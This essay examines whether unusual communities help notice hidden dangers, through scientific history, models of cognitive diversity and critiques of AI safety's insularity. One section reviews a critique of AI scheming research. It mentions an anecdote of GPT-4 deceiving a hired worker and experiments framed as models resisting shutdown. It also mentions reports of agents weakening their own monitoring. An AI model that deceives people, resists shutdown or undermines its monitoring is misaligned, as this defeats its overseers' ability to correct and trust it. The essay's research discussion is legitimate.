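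They first considered how the lower atmosphere usually removes a gas. Sunlight breaks up some gases, rain washes out others, and many react with oxygen compounds, but CFCs resist all three. The molecules therefore drift for decades until they reach a height of about 25 to 30 kilometres, where strong ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer.

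When Molina and Rowland published their 1974 argument that CFCs could destroy ozone, nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. But other chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, and in 1975 balloon measurements showed CFCs at the heights the two men had predicted. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already discovered the chlorine cycle in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the space shuttle. Someone else would probably have connected that cycle to CFCs before long.

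Getting governments to act was much harder. According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, the chemists called for a complete ban at a press conference in September 1974. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* recounts how Rowland campaigned for more than a decade against a $28-billion-a-year industry that insisted its products were safe. A few countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. But according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, international negotiations gained real urgency only in 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. October ozone levels at their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, far more than anyone had calculated. Governments agreed to control CFCs in September 1987, 13 years after the warning.

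### Smoke that nobody counted

For almost forty years, assessments of nuclear war left out smoke from fires. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* explains that strategists debated whether to plan around blast or fire, and chose blast because every explosion was certain to produce it. Scientists studied fallout and later dust, and in 1975 an official panel concluded that the dust from a war would probably cool the planet no more than a large volcanic eruption.

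Other people had imagined worse outcomes. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) mentions a 1947 science-fiction story in which dust blocks out the sun, and an unpublicised 1956 study in which the US Weather Bureau called a new ice age conceivable. Some studies in the 1960s mentioned smoke in passing, but Physics Today reported in 1985 that nobody had quantified its effect until 1982.

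Paul Crutzen and John Birks were the first to estimate the effect of smoke from a nuclear war, in a study for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Crutzen, a former computer programmer in a meteorology department, was by then a prominent atmospheric chemist. He had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil, and when he read the 1975 report he noticed how little attention it paid to fires. Meanwhile, other scientists had been calculating how dust might have killed the dinosaurs after an asteroid struck, and how a dust storm had cooled Mars. Several of them worked with the astronomer Carl Sagan, and in 1983 they predicted that soot from burning cities could cause months or years of deadly cold.

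The group openly hoped to promote arms control. Sagan took the warning to the popular press in October, two months before the paper came out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Critics, who mostly opposed disarmament, attacked the simple computer model. By 1986, results from better models suggested a milder effect, which two climate scientists called a "nuclear fall". Results from much more advanced models have since suggested that a full-scale war might kill perhaps half of humanity.

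Official bodies took up the question quickly. A National Research Council panel recognised its importance in April 1982, and the Defense Department soon asked for a full study. Any effect on nuclear policy is harder to find. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) still recommended that policy take nuclear winter into account.

The people who noticed this danger were outsiders to nuclear strategy but professionals in the sciences that turned out to be relevant. Their existing knowledge of smoke and dust let them see what the strategists had missed without having to be contrarian.

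### A professor and a steam engineer

In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from industry might one day warm the planet. He was a professor of physics in Stockholm and won a Nobel Prize seven years later, but other scientists dismissed the idea as faulty, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2011). Arrhenius himself came to think the warming might be beneficial, with more even climates and more food, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

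Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the atmosphere at home, revived the idea in 1938. He used old carbon dioxide measurements and weather station records to argue that the warming had already begun. Nautilus reports that he calculated people had added 150 billion tons of the gas in half a century and were warming the Earth by about 0.03°C per decade. He expected few scientists to admit that human activities could affect "phenomena of so vast a scale".

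Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". According to Physics World, he also thought that someone outside the profession was bound to misjudge the part that moving air plays in how the atmosphere takes up heat.

Callendar is the clearest outsider in these cases, and experts treated him much as other experts later treated people who worried about AI. But he worked alone, so his success isn't evidence that unusual communities help people notice hazards. He also didn't recognise the warming he noticed as a hazard, because he thought it would do more good than harm.

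Scientists began to take the danger of global warming seriously only in the late 1950s. Weart (1997) calls this "largely a matter of luck", because the important discoveries came from work on unrelated questions. Governments agreed on a first climate treaty in 1992, 96 years after Arrhenius's paper.

### Comparing the cases

| Hazard | Who raised it | Evidence at the time | When institutions acted | Unusual community? |
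|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard, a physicist with no secure post | Nothing sound until fission, then a direct measurement | Committee in 1939, effective secrecy in 1940 | A circle of refugee physicists, from 1939 |
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists | A working technique but no known harm | Moratorium in 1974, rules in 1976 | No |
| Ozone depletion | Two chemists new to the atmosphere | CFCs in the air and known reaction rates | International controls in 1987 | No |
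| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric and planetary scientists | Smoke samples and simple models | Official study within a few years, little clear change in policy | No |
| Global warming | A famous physicist, then a steam engineer | A calculation, then disputed records | Treaty in 1992 | No |

Noticing a large hazard clearly doesn't require an unusual community, but five cases can't show how often insiders notice first. These five are famous because people eventually took them up, and all come from natural sciences with laboratories and instruments. They are also not fully independent, since Crutzen's work contributed to the understanding of both ozone and nuclear winter.

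The list also cannot include any hazard that nobody has noticed. Nuclear winter would have been missing until 1982, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. If every profession is overlooking some dangers today, a strange group of outsiders might be the people most likely to find them, and a history of successful warnings would not show this. Such a history also leaves out outsiders whose correct warnings everyone forgot.

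### When there is nothing to measure

AI may have been a special case. Before about 2010, the danger had no measurable signs, no machine was close to being uncontrollable, and no academic field treated the control of superhuman machines as its own question. A scientist in that position has no experiment to run and little to publish, but someone who enjoys arguing from first principles and whose career doesn't depend on results can still start working on the problem.

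Szilard's story is a test of this explanation, because his problem changed almost overnight while the physicists involved became no more contrarian. Until the end of 1938 he had no suitable element and nothing to measure, and no other physicist was working on the danger. Once news of fission arrived, Fermi thought of the chain reaction independently within weeks, and by March 1939 Joliot's team had published its own measurement of the neutrons.

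Nuclear winter is a harder test because nobody could try it out. Sagan called damage to the atmosphere an experiment that people could perform "once, at most". Bengio similarly argues that nobody has experience of machines smarter than people, and that waiting for irreversible damage would be too late. But Sagan and his colleagues could at least base their calculations on observations of forest fires, volcanoes and Mars, while nobody in 2000 had comparable evidence about superhuman machines.

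The lack of a measurable signal can't be the whole explanation, because Callendar had measurements and the experts still dismissed him. The biologists stopped work without any evidence of harm. But they had a working technique in their own laboratories, and they were the people it was most likely to harm. A working system may therefore matter more than a measurable signal. This fits the timing among AI researchers, many of whom changed their minds only after they could try a capable system themselves.

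Turing and Good had already thought of the danger from AI, but speculative outsiders were probably better placed to keep working on the problem without encouraging news. Szilard, who was almost alone, had given up just before such news arrived. The serious drawback is that the alarms about nanotechnology in the 1990s met the same three conditions, and it is very hard to tell good speculation from bad when nobody can measure anything.

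## Models and experiments on uniform groups and outsiders

A society may be better off with a few groups of speculative outsiders even if most of those groups are wrong. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of when this is true, and psychologists have run experiments on related questions. The results give some support to the idea that it helps for a group to differ from the mainstream, but much less to the idea that it helps for its members to be alike.

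### Why some people should work on the worse idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a molecule whose structure every chemist wants to know. Each chemist has a better chance of finding it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing with toy models. The chemists are rational, so they all choose crystallography, and Kitcher says they "are still working on the problem". Nobody tried the models in case crystallography failed.

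In an invented example, 100 researchers all work on a favoured approach and together have a 0.80 chance of success. If five of them move to a neglected approach, the favoured one's chance falls only to 0.79, because the last few people to join an approach add less than the first few. The neglected approach now has a 0.10 chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − (0.21 × 0.90) = 0.811. Kitcher simplifies his algebra by assuming that at most one method can work, in which case the chances add up to 0.89.

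Moving the five researchers to the neglected approach helps only if its chance of success is above about 4.8%. At 3%, the independent total would fall to 0.796, and the five should have stayed where they were.

In one version of the model, Kitcher gives each method a success probability of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people working on it, p is the limit the probability approaches as n grows, and k sets how quickly it approaches that limit. If N people are split between two methods with limits p₁ and p₂, the best number to assign to the first, more promising method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. With 100 people, a k of 0.05, and limits of 0.8 and 0.1, about 71 people should work on the first method and about 29 on the second, even though the second method's limit is only one-eighth as high.

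Kitcher thinks ambitious chemists might divide themselves like this, though high-minded ones would not. Suppose there is a prize, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it. In the example with 100 researchers, each member of the original crowd has a 0.8% chance of winning, and each of the five who leave has a 2% chance. So even a conventional researcher who wants the prize has a reason to leave.

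Ambition is less effective at drawing people to a neglected approach when the approach needs several people to have much chance of success. If one person working on it alone had a 0.5% chance, that person would do better to stay with the popular approach. Kitcher says several people then need to "jump ship together", and suggests that a laboratory director could take the graduate students along.

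A close-knit group could have an advantage here, because people who trust one another can agree to move at the same time. The founders of the Singularity Institute did something like this in 2000, though Yudkowsky had no career in AI research to leave and there was no prize. But the members of Kitcher's laboratory don't have to resemble one another to move together, because their director can tell them to move.

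His chemists also know about both methods from the start. Senior AI researchers were in roughly that position in 2009, when their panel considered loss of control and judged it unlikely. The model can therefore explain why it was useful for somebody to keep working on the question, but not how anyone came to think of it.

### Why it can help to share less

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, whereas Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, considers researchers who have to find out by trying them.

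In his example, four medical researchers understand an old treatment well and have a new one that might be better or worse. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment that looks best, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but those two get slightly discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40% chance of occurring if it is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

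If all four share their results and update their beliefs correctly, the most optimistic researcher drops from 66% to 46%, and the others drop further. Nobody tries the new treatment again. Since using the old one gives them no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own results, she would have been at about 56% and would have carried on. This bad luck happens 16% of the time.

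Zollman then simulated larger groups. The simulated researchers start with random beliefs. In each round they use the treatment they prefer, see their own results and those of their contacts, and update their beliefs. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better. In 10,000 runs of each arrangement, groups in a ring, where people hear only from their two neighbours, found the better treatment most often. Fully connected groups, where everybody hears from everybody, found it least often, but were much faster when they did. In groups of six, when only one person was still trying the new treatment, that person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in a fully connected group as in the most reliable network.

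In this result, distance between a group and the mainstream helps, but closeness within the group does not. Every member of the Extropians' list could read every message, so the list resembled the fully connected network, which tends to settle on an answer too soon. On this model, the members' distance from university AI departments could have kept the question of AI risk open.

The effect is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had made the treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage in groups of ten fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. The ring also helped little in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully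 connected network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

Limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few researchers, little data in each round, and options that are difficult to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, but they doubt that real communities often meet these conditions. They also point out that researchers can instead keep exploring an option that looks slightly worse, or demand more data before they drop it, while still hearing everything their colleagues have found.

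AI risk before 2010 looks like a hard problem in this sense, with only a handful of people working on it and almost no data, but real examples of the effect are difficult to confirm. Philosophers have often cited the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors abandoned in the mid-20th century and later found to be right. In the usual account, one large study by a prominent specialist called Palmer convinced everyone too quickly that the theory was wrong. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, by Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, argues that the case does not show harm from too much communication, and that other historical examples may be hard to find.

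A more robust finding is that a community does better if its members hold different opinions for a while before they agree. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues list several ways to maintain this temporary variety, including sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change. But too much variety delays agreement on good ideas. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes a later paper in which Zollman found that extreme starting beliefs and limited information each help, but work less well together than either does alone. A group that is both very sure of itself and cut off from its critics may therefore do worse than a group with only one of those traits.

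### When other people's silence looks like evidence

Another family of models gives contrarians a more direct role. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) explains these models with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you go fourth and draw two blue marbles and one red, and the three people before you have all said red.

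The first person must have drawn at least two reds. With your own marbles, that makes either three of each colour or four reds to two blues, so you already have reason to say red. The second person's announcement adds a little to the case for red, and the third person's adds almost nothing, because by then anyone would have said red. You say red, and so does everyone after you. Economists call this an information cascade. The whole group can end up wrong even though everyone reasons correctly, because after the first few turns nobody's announcement contains new information.

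Something similar may have happened with the worry about AI. If many people assume, as Karnofsky once did, that the experts have an unwritten counterargument, each person's silence reassures the others, even though hardly anyone has looked at the question.

Someone who ignores the earlier announcements and reports only the marble they drew helps the group, because everyone later in the line gains a real piece of evidence. Zollman reports that people in experiments sometimes do this, and that it makes their groups more accurate. This is probably the best theoretical argument that an independent temperament helps, but it applies only if the person bases their announcement on their own draw. A contrarian who says blue because everyone else said red adds no evidence and will mislead people who think the announcement reflects a draw.

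### Students, pairs and an imaginary virus

Simulated researchers always follow their instructions, so experiments with people are useful too. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked students to invent a remedy for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, in groups of six. In each of 72 trials, every student combined three ingredients and received a score. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the most effective remedies required the third new ingredient from each path.

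In some groups, all six students could see one another's remedies after every trial. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs that worked separately until the 36th trial. From then on, a member of one pair occasionally visited another pair.

The fully connected groups did better at first. Students tended to copy whatever scored well, and in almost 70% of cases they adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But this put the whole group on one path, and going back to the start of the other meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 trials. None of them found the third ingredient on both paths, while 58.3% of the partly separated groups did, and all of those went on to combine the two.

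The difference is large, though there were only 24 groups in total. All the participants were students at the same French university, and separation produced the variety without any need for unusual personalities. Separation helped only when it led people to do different things. Five of the separated groups fell short, and in three of these all the pairs had happened to follow the same path, so the visitors had nothing new to bring.

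Mason and Watts had found the opposite in an earlier experiment, where better-connected groups did better on a difficult search. Derex and Boyd attribute the conflicting results to the difference in tasks. Mason and Watts's players looked for the best spot on a map and could jump anywhere, so a group stuck in a poor place could easily leave. In the later experiment, some discoveries were out of reach until players had made others. Derex and Boyd also warn that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory may forget skills and invent things more slowly. Using a later model, Derex, Perreault and Boyd found in *Divide and conquer* (2018) that a moderate amount of separation works best.

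The early community was partly separated in roughly this way. Its members argued mostly among themselves in the 1990s and later met AI researchers at conferences. If the experiment's result applies here, the contact mattered as much as the isolation, because a group that stayed apart would not have spread its ideas.

### Outsiders who win contests

The most direct evidence about outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a company that runs contests for other firms. A firm describes a scientific problem its own laboratory couldn't solve, and anyone can send in a solution for a cash prize. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms. The prizes averaged about $30,000, and the contests produced solutions to 49 of the problems (29.5%).

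They then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. People were more likely to win when they rated the problem as further from their own field. In one case, a firm couldn't understand a result in its toxicology research even after consulting specialists, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods routine in her field. But the average effect was small. Each step on a seven-point scale of distance raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%, and the estimate was only just distinguishable from chance.

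Jeppesen and Lakhani also treated women as social outsiders, because they are more marginal in science, and estimated that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4%. That estimate depends on seven female winners. Among all 993 people who submitted solutions, 9 of 113 women won (8.0%), compared with 50 of 880 men (5.7%). These raw figures don't adjust for effort or for who chose to enter, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that women may have entered only when very confident. It would also be odd to cite this result in favor of a community that was about 90% male.

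About 65% of these outsiders had doctorates, and most winners adapted a solution that they or someone else had already developed. In these respects they resemble the chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer more than they resemble Yudkowsky. People who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, slightly more likely to win, which doesn't support the idea that a community of generalists has an advantage.

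Winners also reported spending more time on their solutions, an average of 112 hours compared with 33 for the others. This fits Karnofsky's view that the early community's advantage was the time it spent on the question. However, winners might have spent longer because they could see that their idea was working.

Few participants belonged to anything like a community. About one in ten worked in a team, and teams did no better than individuals. The contests support the idea that someone from another field can see what specialists miss, but they provide no evidence that gathering many similar outsiders together helps.

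### Does autism make people conform less?

If socially odd people care less about what others think, they might find it easier to hold an opinion that others ridicule. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea by comparing how much autistic and non-autistic people go along with a group.

The early studies were small. One used Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant replies. All 17 people in the comparison group went along with the actors at least once, but only four of the eight adults with Asperger syndrome did. The overall difference was not statistically significant. A later study of children, with 15 in each group, found that the autistic children conformed less.

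Studies of adults have mostly not found this. Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues (2018), in *Social Conformity in Autism*, gave 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults a memory test, then showed them wrong answers that supposedly came from four other people. The two groups were equally likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* found that other people's choices between money now and money later influenced autistic and neurotypical adults equally. Neither study used Asch's task, so they are not strict replications, but they are evidence against a general immunity to social influence.

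Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues (2026), in *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism*, tried to explain the mixed results by separating two reasons to conform. People may want acceptance, or they may think the others know something they don't. The researchers preregistered their predictions that autistic people would care less about acceptance but would use information as readily as anyone else.

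Both predictions were wrong. Thirty autistic adults and 30 others rated T-shirt designs, saw what other people supposedly thought, and later rated the designs again. The autistic adults moved towards the group just as much as the others did. In another task, everyone estimated the number of dots on a screen, saw an estimate that supposedly came from other participants, and could revise their own for a small bonus if they got close. Here the autistic adults conformed less, but the difference disappeared when the nine who never changed an answer were excluded.

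The nine people who ignored everyone else were also less accurate and earned less money. The estimates they ignored were worth using, because they were always within 20 dots of the truth. Independence is useful when other people haven't looked at the question, but otherwise it means ignoring what they've learned. It may have helped someone who thought about AI risk in 2005, but it would also make it hard for them to take good advice from a chemist who says that a nanotechnology design won't work.

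These studies also match the early community poorly. In the latest one, the autistic group averaged 33.6 on the questionnaire about autistic traits and the comparison group 17.8, while LessWrong's respondents averaged about 24 in 2012, so most members probably resembled neither group. Resisting a stranger's opinion of a T-shirt for an hour is also very different from resisting colleagues' ridicule for ten years.

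### Being different and being alike

An invented example shows how a group's difference from the mainstream and its internal uniformity can have opposite effects on whether anyone in it takes a danger seriously. Suppose an ordinary person has a 0.1% chance of taking a real danger seriously, and a person with unusual premises has a 5% chance. In a varied group of ten, each person judges the question independently. If the group is perfectly uniform, its members think so much alike that either all ten take the danger seriously or none does.

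| Group of ten | At least one takes it seriously | At least five do, with no persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and varied | 1% | Practically never |
| Ordinary and uniform | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unusual and varied | 40% | 0.006% |
| Unusual and uniform | 5% | 5% |

Being unusual helps in every case. Being uniform makes it much less likely that anyone notices the danger, because ten identical people are no more likely to notice it than one. But if the work needs at least five people, and they can't persuade one another, the uniform group does far better, because if one member notices the danger, they all do. This is the same problem as Kitcher's, where no one gains by being the only person to leave the crowd.

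Persuasion can reverse the result. In the varied group, there is a 40% chance that somebody notices. If that person has better than about a one-in-eight chance of persuading enough others, the varied group is more likely to succeed than the uniform one, even when the work needs five people. So the case for uniformity depends on persuasion being very difficult. The early community persuaded people slowly, but it did persuade some who were not much like Yudkowsky, including Tallinn and eventually Karnofsky. But we mostly hear about the people it persuaded.

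Uniform groups also have trouble with false alarms. If a bad argument is as tempting as a good one, the unusual and uniform group has a 5% chance of accepting it unanimously. In the varied group, nine or ten people on average would remain unconvinced.

Real groups are uniform in some ways and varied in others. The early community was uniform in sex, race and religion, but its members disagreed about politics and about whether AI was dangerous. Huang's *Landscapes and Bandits* models demographic variety separately from variety in how people approach problems. In that model, demographic variety helps most when a group's members approach problems in the same way. If critics are right that the community's members thought alike, this suggests that demographic variety would have helped it more than it would help most groups.

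Being alike could still help a group in ways that Kitcher's and Zollman's models leave out, such as by giving it a shared vocabulary and support against ridicule. Some evidence on how ideas spread suggests this too. People may adopt a strange idea only after hearing it from several others. Zollman explains in his review that such ideas spread best through tight clusters, where a person's friends also know one another. If everyone needs to hear an idea from two people, one popular speaker with a thousand separate listeners will convince nobody, but a few friends in regular contact can convince each other. Some evidence suggests that ideas spread this way on social media, though researchers disagree about it.

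Research on conformity also suggests why company matters to dissenters. Lazzaro and colleagues made their four invented participants agree because earlier work had found that people conform most to a unanimous group. A single friend who also dissents breaks that unanimity. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes five studies of students in which the majority's anger made dissenters feel rejected and encouraged them to leave if another group was available. The Extropians' list and LessWrong could have been that other group for people whose colleagues found their interests embarrassing.

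All of this supports having friends who take your question seriously, but they don't need to share your age, sex or degree subject. Similarity may matter indirectly, because people tend to befriend those who resemble them and trust them more. The same tendency can also divide people. In several models that Zollman reviews, people who listen mainly to those who already agree with them split into camps that trust their own members and distrust everyone else. Such a camp can preserve a neglected idea for years, whether or not it is true.

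### How much is this like finding a hidden danger?

The researchers in Zollman's simulations choose between two known treatments, and every trial gives them some evidence about which is better. People who worried about AI in 2000 could not run trials. They could test whether an argument survived criticism from other members of a mailing list, but agreement among members is much weaker evidence than a patient's recovery.

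Contests differ even more from the case of AI risk. To run one, a firm has to know its problem, describe it clearly and be able to recognise a solution. Recognising and describing the problem was a large part of what the early community contributed. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied people who answered other people's questions, and that ability may have little to do with asking a question nobody else is asking. A contest to find the most important problem a firm had overlooked would be a closer comparison, but it would be hard to decide who had won.

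The virus experiment comes a little closer to the Extropians' situation, because the students couldn't see some of the discoveries until they had made others. But unlike the Extropians, whose messages nobody scored, the students got an immediate score for each remedy, so they soon knew when they had gone wrong.

The general lesson that carries over best is that people facing a hard problem should not all take the same approach. This is advice for a whole society, and it gives no reason to believe any particular group. In the example based on Kitcher's model, the five researchers on the neglected approach make success more likely overall, but their own approach still has a 90% chance of failing. A government could sensibly fund their work without planning around their conclusions.

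The models may also understate the harm of false alarms. If the new treatment is worse, the researchers in Zollman's simulations always return to the old one eventually, so they lose only time by persisting. A false alarm about a disaster can do more harm. In 1999 Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence as fast as possible, largely because he feared nanotechnology.

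## Studies and criticism of the community's blind spots

Critics of the community often grant that its members noticed AI risk early, but argue that the same traits led them to overlook other things, such as the harm AI already does, what they could have learned from social scientists, and how to deal with politicians and the public. Supporting this argument requires showing that people in AI safety neglect a subject more than people with different traits do. Most of the studies don't make that comparison, and most describe the field since about 2020, when it was already far larger than the early community.

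### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In 2024 the journal First Monday published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she kept noticing a tightly clustered group at AI events. When Sam Bankman-Fried began to fund the group's causes in 2022, she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

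Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists and others concerned with existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how it develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers found on the forums. The same community supplies the student's books, career plan and research questions. Forecasts and prizes could easily strengthen its influence, since a forecast that powerful AI is near makes the career look urgent, and a prize pays people to work on problems the community cares about.

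The group is insular in this account, but its members now work throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. The study's abstract, reproduced in a talk notice from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, concludes that they will therefore keep influencing the debate. Ahmed also told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Bankman-Fried's money to get out of a term's teaching, without asking what he believed. Others told Ahmed they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

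Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and don't compare it with others. Many academic fields also recruit students through reading groups and prizes. The study is good evidence that the community passes on its assumptions, but this process would work just as well among people who were neither contrarian nor socially odd.

The study came from a fairly close-knit group. The editors of the journal issue told Hendrix that its papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative, so the contributors reviewed one another's work. This shows that people who don't worry about extinction also turn to sympathetic reviewers, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

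### Chimpanzees and chatbots

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they want better methods because they take existential risk seriously.

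The ape studies began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to repeat this success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every interaction, but when he reviewed the tapes, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the research collapsed.

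Summerfield and colleagues find four similar errors in the two fields.

| Error | Ape language | AI scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on anecdotes | Washoe's "water bird" | A story that GPT-4 hired and deceived a worker, although a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing |
| Weak or missing controls | No estimate of how often an apt sign would occur by chance | Models told to give wrong answers gave them, which obedience would explain |
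| Unclear theory | Researchers expected to know language when they saw it | No agreement on whether following a harmful instruction counts |
| Overstated conclusions | Claims that language was no longer unique to humans | One paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times |

They also think the story around an experiment can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If a model wavers after being told to answer as many questions as possible and then to shut down, researchers may say it is resisting shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that an existential risk.

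Close ties among authors could plausibly lead to such errors. Most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who think superhuman AI may arrive soon. Someone who expects scheming is more likely to see it in an ambiguous transcript, and colleagues with the same expectation are less likely to suggest a more ordinary explanation. But Summerfield and colleagues assert this link without counting the overlapping authors or checking whether outsiders' papers had better controls.

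The history of ape research suggests that people don't need to belong to an unusual community to make these mistakes. The Gardners published in *Science*, one of the world's most respected journals. Ape researchers had ordinary motives for seeing what they hoped to see, including affection for the animals and a chance of fame. Terrace, who exposed the errors, had been one of the enthusiasts. People inside AI safety can correct each other too. Summerfield and colleagues praise one well-known scheming study for comparing two nearly identical conditions, which isolated what had changed the model's behaviour.

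Some of the criticism has also become outdated since July 2025. AI companies have reported agents that weakened their own monitoring during routine work, so researchers no longer have to rely on invented scenarios to see worrying behaviour. Those reports still don't establish what, if anything, the agents intended.

### Publishing among friends

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety came to depend on a few donors, many of them tied to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, grant-makers and company staff often live in the same few cities and sometimes date each other. Most people Transformer interviewed thought the conflicts of interest were handled in good faith.

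Many researchers post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, instead of sending it to academic conferences. A researcher needs "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their answers, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

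David Krueger, the machine-learning researcher who once had trouble interesting his colleagues in AI risk, has collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places. They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they are too busy. Only the first reason is about a close-knit group. People feel short of time when they expect superhuman AI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

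The community's work seems to get little independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. This was a pilot in which one person did all the coding, and it did not apply the same test to ordinary machine-learning papers, which may do no better.

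One study does include a comparison group. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at 12 conferences. About 74% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers. In AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, the figure was 68%. The two fields are almost equally insular despite having different politics, methods and founders. This makes it hard to attribute much of the insularity to the early community's personality, though co-authorship doesn't measure how far colleagues think alike.

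Readers of Transformer also objected that the article was out of date. They said that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, that most participants in a leading programme publish at major conferences, and that universities might look at least as insular in a fair comparison. These readers have a stake in the debate, but their point about universities is a good one.

### The movement's origins

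Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement, make a much harsher criticism in the same issue of First Monday. They trace the goal of building AI with general, human-like abilities to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They use the acronym TESCREAL for the seven overlapping movements they hold responsible, including the Extropians, rationalists and effective altruists. They argue that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building such AI, and that these people talk about "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, with safety protocols for each.

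The criticism is aimed at the people building AI at least as much as at the people who warn about them. Globaia, in a summary for a general audience, notes that the paper concerns the ideologies behind the race to build general AI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains only part of the race, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic got the idea that superintelligence is important from these movements. The early community's links to DeepMind and OpenAI show that much of this is true. If Torres is right, the community's greatest blind spot may have been how its own ideas affected ambitious people.

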